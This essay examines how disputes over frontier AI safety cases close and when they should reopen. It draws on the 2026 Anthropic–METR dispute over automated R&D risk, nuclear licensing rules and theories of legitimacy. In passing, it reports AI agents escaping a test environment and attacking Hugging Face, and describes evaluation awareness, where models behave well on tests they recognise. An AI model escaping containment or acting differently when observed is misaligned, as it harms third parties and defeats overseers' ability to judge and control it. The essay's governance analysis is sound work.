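A dispute can close officially while people still disagree, as in one of the volume's case studies, by Ronald Bayer. In 1973 the board of the American Psychiatric Association voted to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. Opponents forced a referendum of the members, and in 1974 about 58% upheld the board. The vote gave the psychiatrists who lost no new reason to change their minds.

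Pragma-dialectics, the two-party theory of argument from Amsterdam, sets a stricter standard for how a dispute should end. In the concluding stage of a discussion, the parties establish the result together. The proponent must retract the claim if the defence failed, and the challenger must retract the doubt if it succeeded. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call this resolving a difference of opinion, as opposed to settling it, where a judge or a vote ends the dispute and the parties may keep their original views.

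Retracting a claim also leaves a useful record, because people outside the discussion can see what was withdrawn and why. But a developer that publishes a new risk report every few months can change its claims without ever retracting one.

### Anthropic's claim about automated research

Anthropic and METR disagreed for most of 2026 about how well Anthropic had argued that its models posed little risk from automating research and development (R&D). The worry is greatest for AI research, because if each model helps to build a better one, people have less time in each round to check that the result is safe.

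In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used Opus 4.6.

METR published its review in May and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion. It had several objections:

- The survey showed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give accurate answers to such surveys.
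- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument covered only full automation. AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced any researchers, and that could also lead to catastrophe.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the release, its own tests had indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

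Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. The two organisations agreed that the risk was very low, but METR still judged the supporting argument inadequate in that review.

#### The August report

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering February to July, and rated the risk from automated R&D "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as the same rating as before, held with "noticeably less conviction", although the claim METR reviewed in May had put the risk at "very low". The blog also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

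In February, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking the possibility that AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic now also estimated the size of that speedup, which the public version gave as less than a factor of two.

A factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article whose byline also includes a bot, reports that the policy has two tests for automated R&D and that meeting either crosses the threshold. The company meets the first if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It meets the second if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must look likely to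 speed up progress further.

#### METR's findings in November

On 5 November METR published its review of the August section. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

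The same day, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was moving in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the main public figure comes from an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's own judgement was about two, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

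The threshold of two lies inside both ranges, so the measurement alone cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below it. METR did rule out faster growth in computing power as the reason for the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although Anthropic had redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

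Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model also told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That seems far above the threshold, but the policy measures progress in the models, which is a different thing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how the two might be connected:

1. A model's capability depends on computing power and on better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. To reach four while computing power still contributes one, the methods must contribute three. Cotra's rough estimate is that methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast.
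2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a speed-up in methods requires the square of that speed-up in labour, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still, perhaps 10 times in all.

The answer is close to what the staff reported, but it depends on a very simple model of research, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. She also had not taken part in METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version when she formed her view that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

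#### Anthropic's reply and what followed

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat, he said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

The clearest answer came in the prospectus for Anthropic's upcoming sale of shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had written in the documentation for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model met the threshold,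 though it was uncertain.

These statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic also did not concede METR's point about the July models.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in general. He said Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

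The postponement may not have resulted from METR's findings. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's 26 October filing, which came before METR published, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The article also complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. METR's embedded staff may be able to check these dates, but the public cannot.

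### How far the dispute closed

Anthropic and METR were arguing about several questions, and these ended in different ways:

| Question | Where it stands | Type of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Was the risk from Opus 4.6 very low? | Anthropic and METR both say yes | Consensus |
| Did the February report support that claim? | METR says no, and Anthropic has since published a newer report | Loss of interest |
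| Had the July models crossed the threshold? | METR finds it plausible, though most of the researchers closest to the question lean towards no | Open |
| Has Anthropic met its threshold now? | Anthropic determined on 10 November that it has | Procedure |
| Are Anthropic's precautions enough? | Anthropic says it is still evaluating what follows | Open |

Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 for different reasons. Anthropic relied on its February argument, and METR relied on tests and experience from after the release. Their agreement does not fix the argument, and a developer that reused the argument for a stronger model would have no support for its safety claim.

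Anthropic closed the question about its threshold by applying its own policy, which made it both a party and the judge. Its admission that it had crossed its own line is somewhat credible, because a company normally has little reason to admit this. But Anthropic was selling shares at the time, and investors may have been glad to hear that its research was going twice as fast.

Outsiders cannot tell whether sound argument closed the question as well. METR could not publish most of its best evidence, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts its determination rests on. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who said METR's report "is missing too much". He cannot check whether the missing part would change his mind, so he has no reason to retract his doubt.

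### What should reopen an accepted case

Anthropic's determination also shows how an accepted claim can lose its support. In August the company estimated a less than twofold acceleration. By November it expected twofold or more, so readers could no longer rely on the August estimate. The conclusion that the risk is low may still be true, but Anthropic needs a new argument for it. A developer or an authority should reopen a case when one of four things happens.

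**Someone finds a new defeater.** Either the objection or the evidence for it has to be new. Suppose an evaluator objects that Model M lacked an attacker's tools, and a second round of tests then uses tools the evaluator chose. Repeating the objection after that is no reason to reopen the dispute. An old objection can become new if the model has changed. METR, for example, was right to raise evaluation awareness again when it reviewed a stronger model.

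**The system changes.** Buhl and colleagues wanted the developer to state in advance how much a system could improve before it needed a new safety case. Anthropic's August report shows how quickly systems can change. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October. METR's November review therefore covered models that at least two newer ones had already overtaken.

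**An incident can reopen a dispute over a safety case.** This should include incidents at other companies that happened in a way the case had assumed impossible. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, any developer whose safety case relied on a similar environment should have rechecked its case, even if its own agents had behaved well.

**The acceptance expires.** An expiry date reopens a safety case without anyone having to notice a defeater, a change or an incident and persuade others that it matters. When the date arrives, the developer must make its case afresh and again bears the burden of proof. British nuclear sites must review their safety cases about every ten years, even if they have run well. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, as Mowshowitz explains.

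An expiry date is especially valuable when evidence arrives late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had noticed past accelerations only after they happened, and benchmark results always reflect research that is already complete. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in their METR update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). If the tests saturate, a rule that reopens a case only when a score passes a limit will work less well over time.

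Anthropic's policy deals with this by counting what the company expects as well as what it observes. Model M's developer could likewise reopen its case as soon as it expects the next version to solve 50 tasks, instead of waiting for the test. But the developer makes the forecast and could keep its approval by forecasting too low a score, so an evaluator should see the forecasts too.

How long an approval should last depends on how fast capabilities are improving. If Model M's capabilities were improving twice as fast as before, a six-month approval would cover as much change as a one-year approval used to.

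### The American rules for reopening a nuclear hearing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had to decide many times how hard it should be to reopen a safety decision. The tests below applied before the rewrite of its rules that Trump ordered in 2025. They depend on whether the case is still before the Commission.

While it is, a party who wants to add evidence to a closed hearing record must file a motion under 10 CFR 2.326. The motion must pass three tests:

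1. It must be timely. The board may still consider a late motion if the issue is "exceptionally grave".
2. It must address a significant safety or environmental issue.
3. It must show that the new evidence would probably have led to a materially different result.

The party must support each point with sworn statements from experts or people who know the facts. If the motion relies on a confidential informant, the party must identify the informant to the board and ask for an order protecting that person's identity. A party who raises a new issue must also show that the issue depends on information that was not available earlier and that differs materially from the information that was available.

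Once the licence is final, anyone, even without standing, may petition the Commission's staff under 10 CFR 2.206 to modify, suspend or revoke it, or to take other action. The petition must state the action requested and the facts behind it. The director of the responsible office must then either start a proceeding or explain in writing, within a reasonable time, why not. The commissioners may review that decision on their own initiative, but the petitioner cannot ask them to, and American courts have generally declined to review a refusal. The petitioner is therefore guaranteed only a reasoned answer, which is still better than what most outsiders get under the AI Act or SB 53.

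Under the rules, until the record closes, the applicant must show that the plant is safe. After that, the challenger must show that new evidence would probably have changed the result. The Supreme Court reasoned in a 1944 case about transport fares, and again in a 1978 case about nuclear plants, that no decision would ever be final if every new fact gave the parties a right to a new hearing.

#### After Fukushima

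After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Massachusetts asked to reopen the proceeding on renewing the Pilgrim nuclear plant's licence. It argued that the accident had shown that the analysis of Pilgrim underestimated some risks. The licensing board refused, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission upheld the refusal, and the plant got its new licence in 2012. A federal appeals court ruled for the Commission the following year.

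In March 2012, though, the Commission ordered American reactor operators to prepare for the loss of all normal power and to install better instruments in their spent fuel pools. It responded to Fukushima with orders to all plants at once and did not reopen Pilgrim's hearing.

This is a sensible way to treat an incident that bears on many cases, and an AI authority could do the same after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But it leaves local challengers with little say. Although the Commission took Massachusetts's concern seriously, the state could not argue in a hearing about how to address it at Pilgrim.

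### Applying the tests to Model M

Suppose a public authority has heard the dispute over Model M and closed the record. It has found the tests sound and the threshold low enough, but has not yet issued its final approval. In the meantime, only vetted users have access. Three parties ask it to reopen the record. The researcher, a vetted user, has now used Model M to take control of a dozen old infusion pumps and scanners in her laboratory. The engineer reveals that her team dropped ten tasks that the model had solved. The civil group repeats its claim that the threshold of 50 is too high.

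| Test | Researcher | Engineer | Civil group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Yes, if she files soon after the demonstration | No, she knew all along, unless the issue is exceptionally grave | No, it relies on nothing new |
| Significant safety issue | Yes | Yes, because the approval rests on the tests | Yes |
| Different result likely | Probably, because no earlier test involved hospital equipment | Unclear | No, the authority has already considered this |
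| Sworn evidence | Her own statement as an expert | Her own statement, under a protective order | A hospital expert's statement |

The researcher has the best chance, but the developer can fairly object that she could have complained earlier, because the published safety case visibly omitted the hospital tasks. She can reply that her evidence is new, since nobody outside the developer could test Model M on a pump until they had access to it. The authority should accept this reply. Otherwise outsiders would have to object to everything they suspect at the first hearing, or risk losing the right to object later.

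The engineer's case is harder. If the ten tasks were missing from the second round too, adding them back raises the score from 38 to 48, which is still below 50. She would fail a strict reading of the third test, because the authority would have approved a score of 48 as well. But a team that dropped ten inconvenient results may have dropped others, and the authority no longer has reason to trust any of its numbers. An AI authority should therefore change the test so that it also reopens a case when new evidence shows that the old evidence is unreliable, whatever the corrected score would be.

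She would also fail the timeliness test, though she may have kept quiet because she feared for her job. The Commission's exception for grave issues could allow her motion, but applying it is up to the board. It would be safer to measure timeliness from when the information reaches someone who is free to use it.

The civil group rightly loses if the authority gave it a proper hearing on the threshold. If the threshold was never open to dispute, nobody has decided the question, so there is nothing to reopen. The group could then petition the authority after the release, as under 2.206, to restrict Model M to vetted users. The group would get written reasons, perhaps for the first time.

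### Finality and endless challenge

There are good reasons to let a decision stand. The hospital security teams that use Model M to find weaknesses in their own systems need to know it will still be available next month. Objections also take up the time of experts, who are scarce, and a competitor could pay for a stream of objections just to keep Model M off the market.

In frontier AI this danger is mostly hypothetical so far. Few outsiders can get a first hearing, and few have time for a review like the one of the DeepMind case. The more common failure is that a decision stays in place after its support has gone. If an authority copied the nuclear tests today without also copying the hearing that comes first, it would be hard to reopen decisions that nobody had been able to contest.

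A final decision also has to bind the developer, which could otherwise reopen the question by changing its own rules. Mowshowitz expects that if a frontier company crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, it will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore what happened. Some thresholds will have been badly drawn, but a developer that is allowed to redraw one after seeing the result has an advantage that no challenger has. Before raising the limit from 50 to 60, Model M's developer should have to meet the same tests as the researcher: new evidence, sworn statements, and a reason to think the original decision would have been different. Until it does, the old limit should apply.

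A few rules would keep outside challenges manageable. The authority could give one answer to everyone who raises the same point, reject objections that rely on nothing new, and let people raise those objections again when the approval expires. If an approval lasts six months, a challenger whom the authority wrongly turns away does not wait long, so the authority can be strict until then.

The authority can also reopen a case without withdrawing the model. When the researcher files her demonstration, the authority could keep Model M available to hospital security teams and delay general release until it has repeated her experiment. If Model M is already on general release, the authority could tell the developer to block requests that concern medical devices while it investigates. If the challenge proved mistaken, users would have lost one feature for a few weeks, so the authority does not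 need to be nearly certain before it acts. If the developer wanted to publish the model's weights, the authority would have to hear the researcher before the release, when she has had the least chance to find anything.

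## What makes an acceptance decision legitimate

A public authority can close the dispute over Model M with a ruling, but the patients who opposed the release can still ask why they should go along with it. They may think the ruling is wrong and still agree that the authority had the right to make it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict in a fair trial. People who are sure the defendant is guilty can regard the verdict as legitimate because the right court reached it in the right way.

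A decision is procedurally legitimate because of how it was made, and epistemically legitimate because the method tends to reach correct answers. A decision can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. A coin toss between two options is fair but right no more often than chance. An expert who decides alone and in private may nearly always be right, even though the people affected have no say.

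### Fair process, reliable method, or both

Philosophers mostly discuss legitimacy to explain why citizens should obey laws they voted against, but their answers carry over to safety cases fairly well.

Pure proceduralists hold that a fair process is enough to make a decision legitimate. This view is attractive when people disagree deeply, because the developer and the patients might agree on a fair hearing long before they agree on a threshold. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, objects that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would be enough. Nobody would settle the release of Model M that way, so people who want a fair hearing must want more from it than fairness.

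Adding a discussion does not remove the problem. Everyone could argue about Model M for a week, and the authority could then toss a coin between the proposals that still have supporters. Everyone would have had a chance to speak, and no proposal would have had an unfair advantage. If this still seems absurd, the reason must be that the coin takes no account of which arguments were better. Anyone who objects to that is judging the outcome by a standard that does not depend on the process.

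Epistemic views start from such a standard. The strictest, which Estlund calls a correctness theory, holds that a decision is legitimate only if it is correct. The approval of Model M would be legitimate only if the model is safe enough. A developer that lost its case could dismiss the ruling by insisting that its model was safe, and the patients could do the same if they lost. Estlund worries that conscientious people would reject many decisions. He does not think the number of dissenters alone matters, since a crowd of people who each wanted to be king would be no reason to change the law.

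A more moderate view requires only that the decision method is likely to be right, which would imply that the best experts should rule. Estlund replies that people can reasonably refuse to hand over their moral judgement to anyone, so some may know better than others without having the right to decide for them.

His own position, epistemic proceduralism, requires a process that is fair and does better than chance. Of the processes that do better than chance, it must be the one that all reasonable citizens could accept as the best at finding the right answer. A decision can then be mistaken and still be legitimate. The losers also do not have to change their minds, whereas Rousseau thought an outvoted citizen should accept that he had been in error. The patients could comply with the approval of Model M and still say that 50 is too high.

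Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, argues that a democratic decision is legitimate if the process meets conditions of both political and epistemic fairness, without any independent standard for a correct outcome. This suits the dispute over the threshold, where people rank values differently and there may be no correct answer. It suits the factual dispute badly, because whether Model M can take over an infusion pump doesn't depend on how fairly people discuss it.

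### Four conditions for accountable decisions

Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed a more practical test in 1997, while writing about American health insurers. Insurers have to refuse some treatments, and people disagree about which. Many agree that the sickest should get some priority, but disagree about how much total health to give up for them. Daniels and Sabin therefore looked for a process whose results fair-minded people could accept despite these disagreements. As *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* puts it, those who lose out have to be able to accept the moral authority of the people who decided.

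They called the result accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* applies to a Ugandan hospital:

- **Publicity.** The public can see the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance.** The reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would agree are relevant.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker can change it in response.
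- **Enforcement.** Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

The relevance condition rules out some reasons for releasing Model M. A fair-minded patient could accept "hospitals need this tool to find their own weaknesses" as a relevant reason, even if she thought it too weak to justify release, but she has no reason to accept "our competitor launches next week".

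Here is how the four views on who should decide do against these conditions, going by practice in 2026, with American nuclear licensing added for comparison:

| Who decides | Publicity | Relevance | Revision and appeal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, after outside review | Partly. Companies publish risk reports, with redactions | Partly. The reasons concern risk, but the company sets the limit alone | Partly. Criticism can change a report, but the company rules on every objection | Partly. California can penalise a company that publishes nothing or breaks its own framework |
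| Independent evaluator | Partly. METR publishes verdicts, but a developer may redact the evidence | Yes on the facts, no on how much risk people should bear | No. Outsiders cannot appeal against a verdict | No. The terms depend on a contract with the developer |
| Public authority for AI in the US | No. The hacking benchmark is secret, and officials no longer publish their evaluations of models | Partly. Officials stopped Fable 5 under a law about foreign access | Partly. Anthropic could negotiate, but outsiders had no hearing | No. Officials can compel a company, but hardly anyone can make them explain themselves |
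| Open scrutiny | Yes, as far as companies publish | Partly. Anyone can offer any reason, and nobody rules on which ones count | Partly. Objections stay open, but nobody has to act on them | No |
| Public authority for nuclear plants in the US | Yes. The board gives written reasons | Yes. The board admits only issues that matter to its finding | Yes, to the commissioners and then the courts | Yes. Statute and courts bind the regulator |

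The American government does worse than the companies on publicity, although it answers to voters. Its case also shows why enforcement is a separate condition from power. The Commerce Secretary could take Fable 5 off the market in a day, but having that power did not oblige anyone to hear the public or publish a full account. If the patients want a public decider, they should care at least as much about the rules that bind it as about its powers over companies.

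The nuclear entries are generous, because it is hard to meet the requirements for a hearing. But they show that a public AI authority gets low marks because of how governments have set it up so far, and that a statute could raise them.

All four conditions concern the quality of the process. A panel could publish everything, consider only relevant reasons, hear appeals and obey a regulator, and still know too little about hacking to notice that the tests were useless.

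### How often a panel gets the answer right

The Condorcet jury theorem gives a way of estimating how much a panel adds to one person's judgement. Suppose that three reviewers have to say whether Model M would solve fewer than 50 tasks for a real attacker. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer's error makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

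0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is right 89.6% of the time, which is a clear improvement on 80%.

Now suppose that half the time the three share one source of error, such as a flawed test that all of them trust, and so judge as one person. In those cases the panel is only as good as a single reviewer:

0.5 × 0.896 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.848

Its accuracy falls to 84.8%, so the panel loses half of what it gained. Larger panels suffer more:

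| Number of reviewers | Right if all errors are independent | Right if they judge as one half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.0% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | Almost 90% |

Nine reviewers who share a source of error do slightly worse than three who don't, and no number of extra reviewers can raise the panel's accuracy above 90%. For related reasons, theorists dispute Condorcet's conclusion that very large groups are almost infallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, some have proved rival theorems in which a small group does best or even a huge group remains fallible.

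#### Why AI evaluators may make the same mistakes

Reviewers usually become competent by reading the same good evidence, and if that evidence misleads one of them it will probably mislead the others. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' competence is in fundamental tension with their independence, both of which most of these theorems require.

Evaluators of frontier AI are especially prone to making the same errors. Most of what they know about a model comes from its developer, so an error in the developer's records reaches all of them. If METR had not asked, it would not have found out that Anthropic had underestimated the training pressure on its model's reasoning, and a second evaluator working from the uncorrected answer would have made the same mistake. Evaluators also tend to use similar tests, which can saturate at the same time, and many evaluators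 learned the subject at the same few companies. If they use the same AI model to search through thousands of logs, their reports will all miss what that model misses.

The worst shared error comes from evaluation awareness, because evaluators who rely on tests the model recognises all see the same good behaviour. Each reviewer's accuracy on this question then falls below 80%. If it falls to 40%, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, so adding reviewers makes the panel worse.

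An authority can reduce the overlap by giving reviewers different work. One could test the model, another could inspect the training records, and a third could interview staff. Each could write down a verdict before seeing the others'. But reviewers who cannot compare notes will miss some connections, such as a remark in an interview that explains an odd test result, so they could talk after recording their first verdicts. The authority could then ask anyone who changed their mind why.

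#### Why beating chance is too low a standard

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between approving a dangerous model and delaying a safe one. Suppose that 95 of every 100 models that developers submit are safe. A body that approved every model without reading the safety cases would be right 95% of the time, more often than either panel of three, but it would never stop a dangerous model. An authority should therefore measure separately how many dangerous models a method would catch and how many safe ones it would delay.

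Estlund's standard of doing better than chance comes from a theory of democratic law-making, where legislators can often repeal a bad law. It is far too weak on its own for accepting a safety case for a model that might help someone shut down a hospital. His further requirement, that the process be the best of those that reasonable people could accept, is stricter and would rule out a panel of three friends of the developer if a more independent panel were available.

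Jury theorems also don't bear on the threshold of 50. Dietrich and Spiekermann say in *Jury Theorems* that the theorems' main metaphysical assumption is that an objectively correct answer exists. When the parties disagree because they rank values differently, there may be no such answer, which would make an accuracy of 80% meaningless.

### Whether fair procedure makes people accept bad news

Daniels and Sabin offered their conditions as a theory of how people should decide. Many of their readers also expect fair decisions to be easier to accept. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out a plan for studying the framework in practice at the bodies that bought health care for local areas in England. Psychologists and political scientists have tested for decades whether people accept fair decisions more readily, and their results conflict more than either side's summaries suggest.

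#### Tyler's studies

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known defender of the view that people care about process. His *Governing amid Diversity* (1994) reports two telephone experiments, each with 502 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. In one, a committee of Congress considered whether to end federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions. Tyler randomly varied whether the committee represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether it held open hearings or met behind closed doors, and what it recommended. He had already asked people what they wanted, so he knew who had won and lost. The other experiment used the same design for a job training programme for Black Americans.

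Open hearings and a balanced committee both made people rate the process as fairer. They also made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported the committee's decision, even when they disagreed with it. But the outcome mattered much more. Tyler's statistics imply that in the abortion experiment, agreement with the outcome explains about 16% of the variation in willingness to vote that the other factors leave unexplained. The equivalent figures are about 2% for open hearings and 1.5% for a balanced committee. In the training experiment, the three figures are about 10%, 3% and 2%. Tyler warned against exaggerating the influence of procedure. The question about voting probably makes the outcome look more important, since people have a good reason not to vote for a candidate whose policy they dislike, however fairly the candidate arrived at it.

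Procedure has a far larger role in his later work. In *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, Tyler (2007) used interviews with 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. He compared possible explanations for how willingly they accepted the decision, using beta weights, which put different influences on a common scale. For people who had been to court, trust in the authority's motives had a weight of 0.50, the fairness of the procedure 0.33 and the fairness of the outcome 0.22. Whether the outcome was favourable had no significant effect.

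These were survey answers, though, and nobody randomly assigned people to fair or unfair judges. Winning may lead people to remember the judge as fairer. The measures also overlap, because Tyler's index of acceptance included whether people were satisfied with how the official had handled the situation, which is very close to asking whether the official had been fair.

#### The Swedish experiments

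*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) addresses that problem with 27 main experiments in Sweden, mostly with secondary school pupils. In 18 of them, people read about an invented decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes about $290 on average, which the class either donated to Doctors Without Borders or kept for a party. The researchers varied how the decision came about and compared the result with what each person had wanted.

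Three of the experiments resemble choices that a safety authority would face. The numbers are regression coefficients for people's willingness to accept the decision:

| Decision | What the researchers varied | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting one's preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious symbols in schools, 312 adults | Citizens decided in a referendum, or expert officials decided | 0.097 | 0.397 |
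| Class money, 118 people | Before experts decided, people could or could not discuss the question | 0.015, not significant | 0.177 |
| Class money, 210 people | The organisers did or did not force a second vote after one side had lost | 0.135 | 0.249 |

In the experiment on religious symbols, holding a referendum increased acceptance by making the process seem fairer. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378, giving an indirect effect of 0.108. The referendum had no significant direct effect on acceptance (−0.011), so its total effect was only 0.097. Perceived fairness matters a good deal, as Tyler says, but an authority has limited ability to change it. In 25 of the 27 experiments, getting the outcome they wanted also made people see the process as fairer.

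A further experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults, about a local ban on begging, showed the same pattern. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made any difference to acceptance. This gives little reason to expect that moving the decision about Model M from an evaluator to a minister will by itself reconcile the patients to it.

#### What the studies mean for a safety case

Tyler's survey covers people who had a case of their own, met the official and could see how the official treated them. A decision about Model M is a general policy that affects many people who will never meet the reviewers, so the Swedish results are probably the better guide. Tyler's own experiments on Congress, which also concern general policy, are consistent with the Swedish results.

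The Swedish researchers compared procedures that most people would regard as tolerable, but did not test a company's decision about its own product or one whose reasons were secret. The unfair second vote had one of the larger procedural effects, though it is a milder abuse than letting a developer judge its own case. So avoiding a blatantly unfair process may gain more acceptance than improving one that is already decent.

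Some responses to losers do help. Esaiasson and his co-authors found in other research, which combined a survey experiment with a case study, that politicians who listened and explained gained more acceptance than politicians who simply followed majority opinion. It worked only if citizens were convinced that the politicians had paid attention, and those who lost found that hard to believe. A written answer to the patients' own objection is one way to give them evidence. Less is known about appeals. Research has concentrated on what happens before a decision, according to de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022), in *It's Not Over When It's Over?*

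An authority should not choose a fair procedure mainly to keep people quiet. A hearing that made patients more willing to accept a dangerous model would harm them. The experiments measure whether people accept a decision, and a skilful public relations campaign might also increase acceptance.

### Whom the public trusts to judge AI safety

In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of 1,690 American adults from 18 to 29 June, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, and 15% wanted the companies to have it. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answer. Support for particular rules was higher, with 89% wanting independent third parties to review the most powerful models and 81% wanting the government to be able to block a model found to pose a risk.

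People were less sure about the government's judgement. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and more than half chose neither. The government was keeping Fable 5 off the market at the time of the survey, which may have affected the answers. Since 49% wanted the government to decide, some people seem to want it to make the decision without thinking it especially good at assessing models, which is a coherent position if someone else does the assessing.

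Other surveys support this reading. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 54% wanted the government to make the rules and only 16% would let each company make its own. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked who should determine how the most advanced systems develop. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and AI companies came fourth. However, Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI less than people in any other surveyed country trusted theirs.

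All of this evidence is about American opinion, so it leaves out the views of patients in Kenya who might be harmed by a release in California. It is also little help to an authority judging who is reliable, because most respondents have never read a safety case and a popular evaluator can be as wrong as an unpopular one.

### Two hard cases

The positions on legitimacy give different answers when a good process goes wrong and when a bad one goes right:

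| Position | An open, fair hearing approves a model that proves dangerous | An official approves a safe model in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Pure proceduralism | Legitimate | Not legitimate |
| Correctness theory | Not legitimate | Legitimate |
| Reliable method | Legitimate if the method is usually right | Legitimate if the method is usually right, even if nobody can check |
| Epistemic proceduralism | Legitimate if the hearing was also the most reliable method that reasonable people could accept | Not legitimate, because outsiders have no grounds for accepting the method |

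#### A fair process that accepts a false claim

Suppose the authority holds a proper hearing on Model M. The patients and the evaluator speak, three reviewers study the tests, and the authority approves the release and publishes its reasons. Two months later, criminals use the model to take control of infusion pumps.

A correctness theorist has to say that the approval was never legitimate. That judgment would have helped nobody on the day, because nobody knew the approval was wrong. This view would also make every approval provisional, and hospitals and other users could not plan around that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes that a procedure can make a decision legitimate without making it fully just, because legitimacy is the weaker idea. In the same way, a decision can be legitimate even though it is wrong.

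But it matters why the authority got it wrong. If the reviewers had examined medical devices carefully and the criminals found a trick that nobody could have foreseen, the approval was a legitimate mistake. If none of the reviewers knew anything about hospitals, the method had a predictable blind spot. The decision then failed on the epistemic side even though the hearing was fair, and the patients have grounds for complaint beyond bad luck.

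Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will be acquitted, because they regard convicting the innocent as worse. A safety review should do the opposite and delay some safe models in order to stop more of the dangerous ones. A process that usually errs towards release would put the burden of its mistakes on the wrong people, even if it were as open as a trial.

The approval's legitimacy is also no reason to keep it in place after the attack. The patients had reason to accept it while it was the best available judgement, but the attack is new evidence. If the authority ignored it, its decision would be neither correct nor legitimate.

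#### A correct verdict that nobody can check

Suppose that an official approves Model M under a classified standard and gives no reasons, and the model never harms anyone. A patient might say that she would rather have a secret process that protects her hospital than an open one that does not. Her point is fair, and it shows that process is not all that matters.

Her preference assumes that she can tell which process protects her. If one official approves in secret, she cannot know whether the official was careful or lucky, and she has no better grounds for trusting the next approval. Errors in secret methods also tend to persist, because outsiders cannot point them out. Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition rules out such a decision because, in the words of the paper on the Ugandan hospital, "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned".

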